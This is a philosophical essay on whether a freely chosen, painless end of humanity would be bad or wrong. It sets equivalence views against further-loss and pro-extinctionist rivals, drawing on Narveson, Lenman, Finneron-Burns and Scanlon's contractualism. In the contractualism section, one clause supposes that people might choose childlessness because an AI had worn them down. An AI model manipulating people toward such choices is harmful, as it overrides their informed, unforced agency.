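# Would a voluntary end of humanity be bad? Equivalence views of extinction and their rivals

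## What the question asks: dying out and having died out

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Scientists study how likely it is and what could cause it, while philosophers ask whether it would be bad, why, and whether anyone who brought it about would do wrong. The philosopher Émile Torres calls this philosophical inquiry existential ethics. The field is young. Until the nineteenth century, most people in the West believed that no species could vanish, or that God's plan for humanity ruled out human extinction, so they had little reason to ask how bad it would be.

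The field divides most sharply over a peaceful case in which everyone alive freely decides not to have children. No government forbids births, no one kills or sterilises anyone, and people finish the lives they have. After roughly 120 years no one remains. The decision need not be unanimous, since a population whose births stay below replacement for long enough will also die out. Even if a small group remained, it may not last, because a group below some minimum size (estimates run from 150 to 40,000 people) lacks the genetic diversity it needs. The case is also very unlikely. Torres, in Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction*, put the chance that most people will voluntarily stop having children at approximately zero.

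Philosophers use the voluntary case anyway because it removes the killing and the suffering, leaving only humanity's absence to judge. If a nuclear war killed everybody, those harms would be so terrible that nearly any moral theory would condemn the outcome, and two people who condemned it might never discover that they did so for different reasons. Mogensen (2023) reaches the same point in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* by observing that if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody outlives the dead, which leaves the question of why that should matter.

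### The process and the state

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct from Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any suffering, death or coercion involved. Being Extinct is the lasting state that follows, in which there are no human beings. Truthdig compares this distinction to two ways of fearing one's own death. One person fears death because dying may hurt, while another fears no longer existing and would still fear it even if dying were painless.

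The parallel is useful but incomplete. On the most widely accepted account of why death harms the person who dies, which Mogensen sets out, the harm is the difference between the life she had and the better life she would have had by living on. That account explains how a painless death at thirty can be a great misfortune. In the voluntary ending, though, nobody's life is cut short. If Being Extinct is still a misfortune, it is hard to say whose. It might be a misfortune for people who never come into existence, or for humanity considered as a thing in its own right, though both are strange candidates. It may also be a misfortune that befalls no one.

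The last generations of a childless world might be lonely and grow old without nurses or farmers, and some would surely grieve that nothing they had made would outlast them. These troubles belong to the process, Going Extinct, because they would happen to living people, even though the grief is about the prospect of the state, Being Extinct. The ideal form of the thought experiment assumes that none of these troubles occur.

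Being Extinct also has to be compared with something. Mogensen compares possible histories that share the actual past and differ in whether human beings die out by some given date. Whether human history as a whole was worth it is a separate question, since someone could think the story so far a disaster and still expect good centuries ahead, or the reverse. He also raises a problem with this comparison. If the cause that ended humanity in a certain year would otherwise have ended it shortly afterwards, then extinction in that year seems to involve almost no loss, and the same reasoning would apply to any year. Similarly, when a bus kills a pedestrian, it is unclear whether to compare her death with a long life or with surviving the crash for a few weeks, badly injured. For the voluntary ending, a comparison with a humanity that has one more round of children and then stops is unhelpful, because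 people who think the absence of humanity matters usually have in mind the alternative in which it carries on for a long time.

### Bad, wrong, and bad for whom

"Bad" applies to outcomes, while "wrong" applies to acts or omissions by someone who could have done otherwise. If an asteroid killed everyone, that would be bad, but no one would have done anything wrong. In philosophy, an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Mogensen assumes that axiology has some bearing on what people ought to do, but does not assume that nothing else does.

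The difference between "bad" and "wrong" matters here because a voluntary ending consists of billions of private decisions, and most people would say that each couple was within its rights. One can consistently hold that the outcome would be a calamity and that nobody would have acted wrongly in bringing it about. To conclude that someone acted wrongly, one needs a further premise, something like a duty to prevent very bad outcomes even if that means having children one does not want. Many people who would accept a duty to prevent very bad outcomes would balk at extending it that far.

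A separate dispute is whether an outcome can be bad if it is bad for no one, and much of the disagreement over a voluntary end of humanity is an instance of it. According to person-affecting theories, such an outcome cannot be bad, because something is bad or wrong only if it affects some actual person. According to other theories, there is also impersonal value, which makes an outcome better or worse even if it is better or worse for nobody. For example, suppose the year 2500 could have either a billion contented people or no one. Nobody in the empty version is worse off than they would otherwise have been, because nobody exists in it. A person-affecting theorist finds nothing in it to regret, whereas someone who believes in impersonal value may think it far worse than the populated version.

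### What has to disappear

"Extinction" covers several different events. Torres counts at least six types and, in Salon (2023), picked out three. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction also requires that the species leave no successors. In normative extinction there are successors, but they lack some important attribute or capacity.

The differences affect which futures count as the end of humanity. Mogensen imagines a distant future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computer hardware. These minds descend from scans of human beings, and their psychologies and virtual bodies are much like those of people now. The species would be gone, yet many people would hesitate to equate that future with an empty planet. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines cases in which the species survives but something else does not. In one, a virus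 spreads across the Earth and removes everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies go on living, but without complex language, art or science, and she suspects that many people would deny that humanity had survived. In another, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. The species is not strictly extinct, but she writes that "it does seem that humanity is over".

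Her examples suggest that people who worry about extinction often care about what human beings can do more than about the species as such. Final extinction makes it unnecessary to settle that, at least to begin with, since everything goes at once: the species, its abilities and any heirs that might have carried them on. From here on "extinction" without an adjective means final extinction. (Some definitions of humanity would count even an intelligent machine as an heir, which becomes a live issue only once a machine enters the story.)

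If people stopped having children, the rest of life would remain. Mogensen counts every being with moral status, including animals, in the value of the future, and humanity could die out this way without harming them. A judgment about humanity's absence therefore has to account for the many animals that would still be alive.

### One sum, three families

Almost everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least so far as it brought human suffering or involuntary early death. Most people who would welcome the end of humanity accept it too. But this view doesn't settle whether an ideal voluntary ending would be bad, because such an ending would involve neither.

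Torres sorts the positions that go further into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad or wrong only so far as Going Extinct is bad or wrong. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is a source of badness or wrongness in addition to Going Extinct. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct would be better than humanity's continued existence, although nearly all who hold such views condemn killing as a means to it.

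A simple sum shows where they part:

total badness = *G* + *L*

*G* is the badness of the process, Going Extinct. *L* is the badness of the resulting state, Being Extinct, compared with humanity continuing. *L* is zero on equivalence views, positive on further-loss views and negative on pro-extinctionist views. The consensus view holds only that *G* is above zero whenever there is suffering or involuntary early death. In the ideal voluntary ending, *G* is zero, so the total badness equals *L*, and judging the case means judging only *L*.

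*L* is a comparison, so a negative value means only that an empty world would be better than one in which humanity continues. Someone could accept this and still think both worlds would be bad.

The sign of *L* can also depend on forecasts. Finneron-Burns describes a scenario, "Hell on Earth", in which every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. She argues that someone who values humanity for its flourishing should apparently accept that extinction would not be bad in those conditions. So two people with the same values could disagree about whether *L* is positive or negative only because they expect different futures. Equivalence theorists make the bolder claim that *L* is zero whatever the future would have held.

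That claim looks less secure once animals are considered. *L* is usually set at zero because no one would be around to suffer from humanity's absence, but animals would still be around. If elephants, for example, fared better without poachers and farmers, humanity's absence would be good for them, and *L* would fall below zero by the equivalence theorist's own person-affecting standard. Defenders of the view can avoid this by restricting it to what extinction does to human beings, as they generally do. That restriction is reasonable when asking whether extinction would be bad for people, but it is harder to justify for the broader question of whether extinction would be bad.

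### Two worlds

The voluntary ending isolates *L* by removing the deaths. Torres also has a thought experiment that holds the deaths constant instead. World A contains 11 billion people and World B contains 10 billion. An identical catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each world, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. The question is whether what happened in World B is worse.

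If *D* is the badness of 10 billion deaths and all the suffering that goes with them, the total badness is *D* in World A and *D* + *L* in World B. An equivalence theorist says that the two catastrophes are equally bad, because 10 billion people die in each and "extinction" just means that the dead include everyone there was. A further-loss theorist says that World B's catastrophe is worse, possibly by an enormous margin, which was Derek Parfit's point in comparing the death of 99 percent of humanity with the death of all of it. A pro-extinctionist says that *L* is negative, so World B's catastrophe is less bad than World A's, though still dreadful because *L* offsets only part of *D*.

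Torres asks whether a man named Tom, if he caused both catastrophes, did something extra wrong in World B. Equivalence theorists answer that he did not, because he killed 10 billion people in each world and those killings are all that he did wrong. Further-loss theorists will probably want to say that he did, but they need a premise about what agents owe to the future as well as one about which outcomes are worse. A pro-extinctionist who forbids killing has no reason to think better of Tom for causing extinction.

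The word "identical" matters because it excludes differences that a real disaster could create between the two worlds. The survivors in World A would mourn and go hungry, which would add suffering that World B lacks. The victims in World B might die knowing that everyone else was dying too, which could itself be a torment. Anyone whose intuition about the thought experiment is based on the survivors' misery or the victims' despair is still judging *G*.

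Torres also draws the disagreement as a graph, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and total badness on the vertical. As a catastrophe spreads over a week, the line climbs steadily, because each death adds as much badness as the one before. All three families can accept this slope. They disagree about what happens once 100 percent of humanity is dead. The equivalence theorist's line levels off, the further-loss theorist's jumps straight up, and the pro-extinctionist's drops. The height of the jump depends on how much one thinks humanity's future would have been worth. It might be an inch or so for a modest loss, or miles on the same scale for those who expect a vast and happy future. If one redraws the graph for the voluntary ending, the line stays at zero until the last person dies of old age, then stays flat, jumps or drops, depending on the view.

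If the same future is lost in both cases, it is inconsistent to hold that World B is worse than World A but that a voluntary ending would be fine, though many people will be tempted to. The same *L* separates the two worlds and makes up the whole of the voluntary ending. To keep both judgements, one would have to say that the absence of humanity is bad only when someone imposes it. This has some plausibility, since the victims in World B presumably wanted there to be people after them, while the childless billions did not, or did not want it enough. But then the bad thing is that living people's wishes were overridden, which is a fact about how humanity ended and so belongs in *G*. Anyone who reasons this way is an equivalence theorist with a longer list of what can go wrong in Going Extinct, and has to deny that the catastrophes in the two worlds were identical.

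## The equivalence view: extinction is only as bad as the way it happens

Equivalence theorists think that an ideal voluntary ending would not be bad at all. Their reasoning is short enough to set out in steps:

1. An outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone.
2. After extinction there are no human beings, so no one lives through Being Extinct.
3. The people who would have been born had humanity continued are never conceived. They never exist, so the absence of their lives deprives no one.
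4. Therefore Being Extinct is bad for no one.
5. Therefore Being Extinct is not bad, and extinction is exactly as bad as Going Extinct.

In terms of the earlier sum, *L* is zero, which leaves nothing to regret in the ideal voluntary ending.

The first premise is the person-affecting idea. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva, 2015) discusses a comparative version that Parfit called the Narrow Person-Affecting Principle. The idea is attractive because what people ordinarily call bad, such as hunger or bereavement, is bad because of how it affects somebody. Anyone who thinks something can be bad without affecting anybody seems to need to explain what is bad about it.

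The fact that no one is left after extinction does not by itself show that humanity's absence is bad for no one. Most people think a woman's death can be bad for her even though she is no longer around. The argument requires the stronger claim that no one who ever lives is worse off because humanity is absent. That includes people who died long before the end and whose unfinished work may have depended on successors. An equivalence theorist has to either deny that the dead can lose anything in this way or count such losses as part of Going Extinct, which stretches the term.

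The claim about people who are never conceived is easier to defend. Jan Narveson argues in *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations* that he did not make the non-existent Algernon Narveson worse off by not bringing him into the world, because there is no Algernon to be worse off. To the suggestion that he owed it to the universe to create Algernon, he replies, "I don't owe a thing to the universe."

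(Some philosophers reach an equivalence view about wrongness, as opposed to badness, through contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles no one could reasonably reject rule it out. That route doesn't need the premise about what makes outcomes bad.)

### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson first developed his position to defend utilitarianism. Critics had objected that the theory requires people to have as many children as possible, provided the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that they had misread the theory. He took "Everyone should be as happy as possible" to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which does not imply that anyone should create more people.

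He tests the point with some arithmetic. Suppose there are *N* people whose total happiness is *H*, so that the average, *H*/*N*, is 1. A couple knows that any child of theirs would have a happiness of 2. After the birth the average is

(*H* + 2) / (*N* + 1)

which is greater than 1. In a population of ten, it rises to 12/11, or about 1.09. The couple seem to have increased the general happiness, and so to have had a moral reason to have the child.

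Narveson thinks this is a trick, and he illustrates it with an imaginary country, Fervia. The king announces that the Fervians will soon be much happier, because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to become part of the country. The average will go up, but only because the Martians will now count as Fervians, and no Fervian who heard the announcement will be any happier. The baby raises the average in the same way. Setting aside the parents' delight and other side effects, nobody who already existed is happier, and the baby is not happier than it was before it was born.

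This works well against anyone who claims that the birth benefits the existing population, but less well against someone who claims only that the world now contains more happiness. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, had said that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones. Narveson calls this preference purely a matter of taste. He points out that we have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many promises as possible so that we can keep them. Similarly, duties towards people do not include a duty to create more people to have duties towards.

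I think the analogy succeeds for duties, but Smart could accept everything Narveson says about promises and still prefer the larger universe, because happy lives may not be like kept promises. Many people think the world is better for containing a happy life, but hardly anyone thinks it improves each time somebody makes a promise and keeps it.

At the end of his 1967 paper, Narveson says he thinks a universe with people in it would not be morally better than one without, at least on utilitarian grounds. He allows that people might have a duty to have children in one case, when the existing population will suffer unless it grows, and he suggests that the public could punish those who refuse. He expected such cases to be exceedingly rare. But a population that has stopped having children could easily be one, if its last members grow old with nobody to look after them. So even on Narveson's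 view, people have no duty to continue the species only if the ending is as painless as the thought experiment stipulates.

Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, again put the well-being of existing people first. Philosophers usually remember the position by the slogan, quoted in *The Time Relative Account of Interests*, that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, applied the idea to the whole species, arguing that people who do not exist cannot join a social contract or hold rights against the living, so neither contractualists nor libertarians have grounds for a duty to keep humanity going. Utilitarians have such grounds only if they want to maximise total happiness. Narveson concluded that human beings share an interest in survival, which they sustain by choosing to have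 children, and that this interest does not justify coercing them.

Narveson wrote *Population and Having Children Now* much later, after he had given up utilitarianism. In it he still denies that parents confer life on a child, because before the child exists there is no one to receive it. But he also asks whether the fact that a child would be happy is in itself a good reason to have it, and answers "of course!" He says the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing. If so, a humanity that stopped having children would forgo something good, even though there would be no one it had failed to benefit.

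Narveson limits the concession by asking why the goodness of these lives should matter to us. He answers that either we happen to like there being happy people, or they are useful to the people around them. Neither answer gives a contented population that has lost interest in having successors much reason to have them. Still, Narveson's later work better supports the claim that nobody has a duty to continue the species than the claim that nothing of value would be lost if it ended.

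### Sooner or later

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, approaches the question through timing. Humanity will not last forever, so the alternative to extinction now is extinction later. Handfield explains in *A good exit* that the stars will eventually go out, leaving too little energy for living organisms, and he knows of no serious rival theory in cosmology on which our species could survive indefinitely.

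Suppose that in one history humanity dies out in the year 2200 and in another it lasts a million years longer. Each history has a last generation, which suffers whatever is bad about being last. Viewed from no particular date, each history contains this misfortune exactly once. Postponing extinction changes who suffers the misfortune but doesn't remove it. Lenman therefore concludes, in words that Handfield quotes, that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when extinction happens.

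Extinction can matter a great deal to the people who would be last. Lenman compares their dismay with that of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they can't. People want successors who will think about them and carry on what they cared about, and many of their projects cannot fully succeed without support from later generations. Lenman regards this wish as reasonable, and even as part of a good life, but not as overriding. Some people take it too far by having children however bleak the children's prospects, and it should give way when successors would suffer greatly.

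The argument about timing is persuasive about the harm of being last, but a longer history may differ from a shorter one in other ways. A million extra years would contain tens of thousands more generations. If their lives add value, the two histories differ enormously even though each has only one ending. Similarly, everybody dies exactly once, yet most people think it matters whether they die at eight or at eighty. Lenman could answer that someone who dies at eighty gets the extra years herself, whereas no such person gets the extra generations. But that answer relies on the person-affecting premise again, so the argument from inevitability will not persuade anyone who already rejected that premise.

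Handfield raises a different worry, which applies even if one accepts the premise. At any given date, postponing extinction would benefit the people who would otherwise be last, because their projects would have someone to continue them. The new last generation would suffer the misfortune of being last, but this doesn't count against postponement, because its members would not otherwise have existed. So there are always person-affecting reasons to add one more generation, whichever generation would be last. There are also such reasons for the sake of people who lived somewhat earlier. Handfield notes that if people abandoned philosophy shortly after a living philosopher's death, that would threaten her projects much more than it would threaten Plato's.

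This is a difficulty for equivalence theorists but doesn't refute their view, since these reasons come from what living people want. The reasons are strong when extinction is imposed on a generation that hoped for successors, but much weaker when a generation has freely decided that its projects can end with it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has made observations similar to Lenman's, and ties the hope that others will live on after us to a specific way of valuing things. Cholbi replies that this hope probably doesn't require valuing things in that way, and notes that the same criticism applies to Lenman's claim that extinction can seem bad only from the perspective of a particular generation.

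### The highest possible death toll

Torres, who accepts the equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks human extinction poses no moral problem of its own. In this view, everything bad about it can be described in ordinary words such as "suffering" and "killing". If enough people choose to be childless, "extinction" is just the name for the result.

Torres still holds that a violent extinction would be the worst catastrophe possible, because no other could kill so many people. Torres thinks most of us fail to grasp how terrible it would be. The philosopher Günther Anders argued that human beings cannot respond adequately, in thought or in feeling, to an event of that size. Psychologists have found something similar with smaller numbers. One more death feels significant when it raises the number of murders from three to four, but not when it raises a war's death toll from 1,984,723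 to 1,984,724.

Torres suggests breaking large death tolls into smaller ones, so that a million deaths becomes ten sets of 100,000. Treated this way, the killing of 8 billion people is 8,000 separate disasters that each kill a million people. Victims' despair at knowing that everyone else is dying too could make it even worse.

So an equivalence theorist has strong reasons to prevent extinction by catastrophe, and Torres favours doing so. But the view affects how much priority this deserves. If a disaster kills 99 percent of 8 billion people, 80 million survive. For an equivalence theorist, killing them too would add 80 million deaths, which is appalling but makes the total only about one percent worse. If one weighs risks by the expected number of deaths, a one percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as 80 million certain deaths. Many further-loss theorists would think the risk to everyone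 far worse.

### If everyone died without pain

Suppose that everyone on Earth is killed in the same instant, without pain or warning, and nobody is left to mourn. If only suffering could make Going Extinct bad, this mass killing would be no worse than the voluntary ending, which is very hard to believe.

Whether an equivalence theorist has to believe this depends on whether death harms the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, apparently because we are not around to experience it. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have to say that the killing was not bad for its victims. She could still say that the killer acted wrongly because nobody had consented, but she would struggle to say what the killer had taken from them.

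The better option is the account of death's harm that Mogensen sets out, which philosophers call the deprivation account. Handfield accepts it and rejects Epicurus's inference. He cites a precise version by Ben Bradley, on which the value of an event for a person is

*V*(actual history) − *V*(nearest history without the event)

where *V* measures how good a history is for that person. Take a woman who is killed at forty and would otherwise have lived to eighty, and count each year of her life as one unit. Her death has a value for her of 40 − 80 = −40. She doesn't have to experience this loss for it to be real. Adding up the losses of everyone alive makes *G* enormous, even though nobody felt a thing.

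The same formula also explains why an equivalence theorist can treat the voluntary ending differently. If a man is never conceived, we might assign a figure to the history in which he lives, say 80. But we arguably can't assign one to the history without him, because there is no one for that history to be good or bad for, so the subtraction has no answer. Some philosophers would assign zero to non-existence. The result is then 0 − 80 = −80, which makes never having been born a greater loss to him than dying at forty was to her, and the equivalence view fails. Much of the dispute about extinction is over whether assigning that zero is legitimate.

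Equivalence theorists who accept the deprivation account cannot argue that Being Extinct is harmless simply because no one will be there to notice it, since the dead do not notice what they have lost either. Their argument has to rest entirely on the difference between people who existed and lost something and people who never existed.

It also makes the badness of a killing depend on what its victims would otherwise have had. Da Silva imagines people who die early but in exchange have a short period of well-being so intense that their lives are better overall than they would have been. He thinks it is plausible that early death does not harm these people. If everyone alive were in their position, extinction would be bad for no one on a strict person-affecting view. An equivalence theorist who still objected would have to cite something other than lost welfare, such as the fact that no one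 asked the people who died.

### If a flourishing society chose to stop

Suppose that humanity is peaceful and prosperous, and that its descendants would flourish for another million years. Everyone freely decides not to have children, only because they would enjoy the quiet, and the last of them die contented. If those million years of happy lives would have had any value, giving them up for some quiet seems a great loss. Yet an equivalence theorist must say that the absence of those later generations does not make the short history worse than the long one.

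Handfield observes that person-affecting theories tend to regard populations made up of different people as either equal in value or incomparable. If the two histories are exactly equal, a small improvement to one should make it better than the other. One extra pleasant afternoon for the last generation would then make the childless history better than a million years of flourishing. Calling the histories incomparable avoids that result, because a small improvement to one need not then make it better than the other. But in that case *L* has no value at all, rather than a value of zero, and the equivalence theorist can say only that the childless history is not worse, which is less than many defenders of the view want.

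Da Silva thinks the person-affecting premise is mistaken. He agrees that potential people cannot be harmed, but he thinks the history of the world would still be better if extinction came later, because it would contain more of what makes life worth living. He draws on Jeff McMahan, who argues that giving someone a good life benefits them even though it doesn't make them better off than before. According to McMahan, we have a reason to create a better-off person rather than a worse-off one, which suggests that we also have a reason to create the better-off person rather than nobody. Da Silva adds that large enough gains to living people could make up for the loss of future lives, so he would not condemn every voluntary ending. I doubt that a small gain, such as some peace and quiet, would be enough.

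Defenders of the equivalence view can try to explain the reaction away. Da Silva himself suggests that people may be averse to extinction because they imagine it together with suffering, which this case excludes. On Lenman's account, people imagine the society as their own and feel the disappointment of having no successors. On Narveson's, they simply like the idea of a populated world. These suggestions probably account for some of the reaction, but they do less to explain why someone might feel the same regret about a society on a distant planet that had no connection with us. McMahan also uses a case about populating a distant planet to explain why extinction strikes people as bad, though Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, concludes that McMahan's argument doesn't quite establish what he wants it to.

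The view is harder to defend if the future would have been wretched. Da Silva finds it implausible to deny that one should choose extinction now over a million years of lives not worth living. An equivalence theorist who holds that *L* is zero whatever the future holds seems committed to denying it. In 1967 Narveson would not have denied it, because he thought there was a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. He argued that a couple who have a miserable child break a duty to prevent misery, while a couple who have no children can't break a duty to make their children happy. Decades later he largely withdrew this, holding that a child's bad prospects do not by themselves rule out having it, since before birth there is no one to harm. He made an exception for a baby who would foreseeably be born with a horrible and soon fatal disease.

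The later position is more consistent, but it implies near indifference between an empty world and a miserable one. The earlier position is easier to accept, but it causes a problem for the flourishing society too. Even a million very happy years would include some people whose lives were not worth living. If their misery counts against continuing, and everyone else's happiness does not count in favor of it, then *L* is negative and the society did well to stop.

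## The contractualist version: whom would a voluntary ending wrong?

A contractualist can leave the value of *L* open and ask whether anyone has a complaint. On this theory, acting wrongly means acting in a way one could not justify to other people. If nobody has a complaint against a generation that stops having children, that generation has wronged no one.

### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon set out the theory in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In his formula, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". "Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs about where the principles would lead. "Unforced" excludes agreement made under threat or from too weak a position to hold out for better terms. "General" means that the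 principles are for everyone to live by. A version of the formula in Scanlon's lectures *The Significance of Choice* requires those who might reject a principle to be "suitably motivated". This means roughly that they are looking for terms others could accept too, and not vetoing every principle that burdens them at all.

Contractualism doesn't require anyone to actually make an agreement. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls the name "contractualism" unfortunate because it suggests that morality is based on an agreement, when the central idea is that people should be able to justify their actions to one another. A real decision to end humanity is easy to mistake for the hypothetical agreement. Everyone might choose childlessness because they had false beliefs about the future, or because an AI had worn them down, and their choice would not show that the principle behind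 it passes the contractualist test.

To apply the test, we compare the strongest objection to a principle permitting an act with the strongest objection to a principle forbidding it. The principle that faces the weaker objection stands. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) sets out two restrictions that Scanlon places on these objections. They cannot appeal to impersonal value, and each individual's objection must be considered separately. For example, a thousand people who would each have a headache cannot combine their objections to outweigh that of one person who would lose a leg.

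In her doctoral thesis, *What We Owe to Future People* (2015), Finneron-Burns explains the ban on impersonal value by comparing unfair treatment with the destruction of a natural landmark. A person treated unfairly can complain that others owed him better. People who loved the landmark may object to losing it, but its value in itself gives nobody grounds for complaint. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe each other, and he accepts that morality may include more. Finneron-Burns therefore allows that someone who destroys the landmark may do wrong in a wider sense without wronging anyone.

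### Four reasons against extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Her thesis gives a fuller version of the argument.

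The loss of future people might mean that the people we fail to create are victims. Finneron-Burns replies that wronging someone means disregarding their interests, and if we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, there is never a person whose interests we disregarded. Finneron-Burns also cites the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who argues that existence is a condition for having interests rather than an interest itself, so never existing cannot set back anyone's interests. The loss could instead mean that the world lacks the value those lives would have had, but that value is impersonal, so it is not a ground for rejecting a principle.

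This does not exclude future people in general. Someone who will in fact be alive in 2300 has the same claim to a justification as a neighbour. Finneron-Burns's article *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (2016) counts future people but not merely possible people. After a voluntary ending, everyone who might have been alive in 2300 is merely possible.

Finneron-Burns deals with the end of civilisation more briefly. Nobody would be there to lament it, and she thinks that art and science matter only so far as they matter to human beings. (Her thesis credits G. E. Moore with this idea, but it is Henry Sidgwick's. Moore argued against it by imagining a beautiful world that nobody ever sees.) Her contractualism excludes the loss of civilisation because it bars appeals to impersonal value, not because nobody would be left to mourn. Living people who care whether physics or music continues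 can still object on their own behalf, but they would be objecting to what happens to their own projects, which she counts among the psychological harms.

Pain and early death are more straightforward grounds for objection. Victims would have an overwhelming objection to a principle that permitted surgeons to remove everyone's ovaries and testicles, or soldiers to kill everyone able to reproduce. The psychological harms include despair at knowing that no one will come after, and the loss of control over whether to have children. Following Samuel Scheffler, Finneron-Burns finds it plausible that the prospect of extinction would sap most people's motivation and their confidence that what they do is worthwhile. For instance, a researcher might see little point in looking for a cure for cancer if no one would be around to receive it.

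Despair of this kind could occur even if births stopped without coercion, so the easiest voluntary ending to defend is one that people are at peace with. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a world in which everyone prefers extinction through childlessness to the alternative, and the old are looked after, for example by insentient robots. Finneron-Burns concludes that if an ending were "universally voluntary", harmed no one and infringed no one's rights, people probably could not reasonably reject a principle permitting it. She struggles to imagine a real policy that would qualify.

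Finneron-Burns allows that such an ending might still be impersonally bad. A contractualist can therefore hold an equivalence view about wrongness and a further-loss view about badness. She doubts that calling the ending wrong as well as bad would add anything. But it would add at least that people have to avoid the ending, since morality sometimes lets people allow a bad outcome. And if destroying a landmark can be wrong in a wider sense, then presumably ending humanity can be too. Her argument supports the claim that an ideal voluntary ending wrongs no one, which is weaker than the claim that it would be permissible all things considered.

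### Whose consent, and to what

Finneron-Burns holds that secretly and painlessly sterilising the whole population would wrong people even if they never knew and so never suffered. Because the agreement in Scanlon's test is only hypothetical, people can have an objection to something without knowing that it has happened to them. (In practice they would soon notice that no one was getting pregnant, so they would grieve anyway.) Even if nobody wanted children, so that nobody's life went any differently, the steriliser would have made a decision that belonged to other people without their consent.

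A generation might also make the decision for its children. Suppose every adult consents, and all prospective parents gladly take a drug that does nothing to them but leaves their children infertile. If taking the drug changed when the parents conceived, these particular children would not otherwise have existed, so they cannot say that they would have been better off without it. Finneron-Burns discusses a similar case, in which a woman named Hilary is considering conceiving in the summer although she knows that any child she conceives then will be blind. If she waited, she would have a different child. Finneron-Burns argues that the blind child, Ian, can object to a principle that burdens him with blindness, and that Hilary cannot justify her choice to him by pointing out that he would not otherwise exist. By the same reasoning, the infertile children have a complaint, because they never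 had a choice about becoming parents and their parents could not consent for them.

It follows that people who deliberately have infertile children may wrong them, even if the children would be glad to be alive, while people who have no children wrong nobody. Some readers will find this perverse, though it is less so given what else the parents could have done. Finneron-Burns holds that parents of a child with a sufficiently good life act wrongly in withholding a further benefit only if the benefit would matter more to the child than the sacrifice would to them. The parents who took the drug could have had fertile children by not taking it. A couple who could have only infertile children because of a disease would have to give up parenthood to avoid having them, so their children's complaint would be much weaker.

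Finneron-Burns notes that people could act wrongly by failing to stop an asteroid they could have stopped, if the impact would cause existing people pain or early death. Suppose nearly everyone is content to let it hit. Their consent doesn't remove the objections of the few who want to live, and one such person's objection is enough to make letting it hit wrong if deflecting it would place only a modest burden on others. If the asteroid is two centuries away, though, a population that stops having children will be gone before it hits, and contractualists have no obvious reason to prefer deflecting it.

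### From one refusal to everyone's

The case for a voluntary ending starts from the claim that no couple acts wrongly by declining to have a child. Finneron-Burns defends this by comparing a principle that requires people to have a child whenever the child would have a good life with a principle that doesn't require this. Unwilling parents can object to the requirement because of pregnancy, childbirth and the loss of choice, whereas the only people who would object for their own sake to having no requirement are merely possible. She then extends the conclusion from couples to the species in a single sentence, saying that since no one has to have children just because their lives would be good, "analogously" human beings in general do not have to create more human beings for that reason.

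The argument has a gap at the word "analogously", because acts that seem innocent one at a time can do serious harm together. Finneron-Burns has an example that shows this, although she uses it for another purpose. Carol would rather not pay for a hybrid car, and a principle that lets everyone drive whatever they like would spare her the expense. Her exhaust alone makes no noticeable difference to anyone. But if everyone acts on the principle, Fred, who lives in the future, inherits a polluted environment that damages his health, income and food supply. Fred's objection to the principle is much stronger than Carol's objection to buying the hybrid, so the principle fails, and Carol's driving is less innocent than it seemed.

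Suppose a man wants to marry, but every woman he meets turns him down. He may be lonely for the rest of his life, and the refusals together cause his loneliness, just as the cars together cause Fred's pollution. Yet the women do not wrong him, individually or collectively. A principle that obliged one of them to marry him would impose far more on her than he could reasonably ask.

Both men lose something important through what many other people do. The difference is that a modest sacrifice by each driver would help Fred, whereas only an enormous sacrifice by someone would help the suitor. Having an unwanted child is also a great deal to ask of someone, which makes a voluntary ending more like the suitor's case than like Fred's. In the ideal version it is easier still to defend, because no living person is left in the suitor's position. (The dead might be. Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do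 We Owe the Past a Future*, defend the view that failing to promote the good for which past people made great sacrifices can wrong them.)

Scanlon's principles are for the general regulation of behaviour, so testing a permission to stay childless means imagining that everyone uses it. In a less than ideal ending, a last generation with no one to look after it would have real complaints. Finneron-Burns leaves open that an existing person's needs might sometimes require a birth, as when parents could save a sick child by having a sibling who can donate bone marrow. But the last generation could complain only about a lack of care, and adequate robots would meet that need as well as babies would.

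The comparison of burdens also suggests that a voluntary ending need not be as unanimous as Finneron-Burns makes it. She points out that one standpoint with a legitimate complaint can be enough to reject a principle, and a woman who despairs at humanity's end has a complaint even if all her neighbours are serene. To reject the permission to stay childless, however, her complaint would have to outweigh the objection of each person whom the alternative would push into parenthood. Given how heavy Finneron-Burns thinks that burden is, it probably would not. The woman could certainly reject a principle that *required* everyone to abstain from having children. Finneron-Burns thinks people could reject such a principle even if it made each of them materially better off. So an ending that some people hated might still wrong no one, provided that they remained free to have children themselves.

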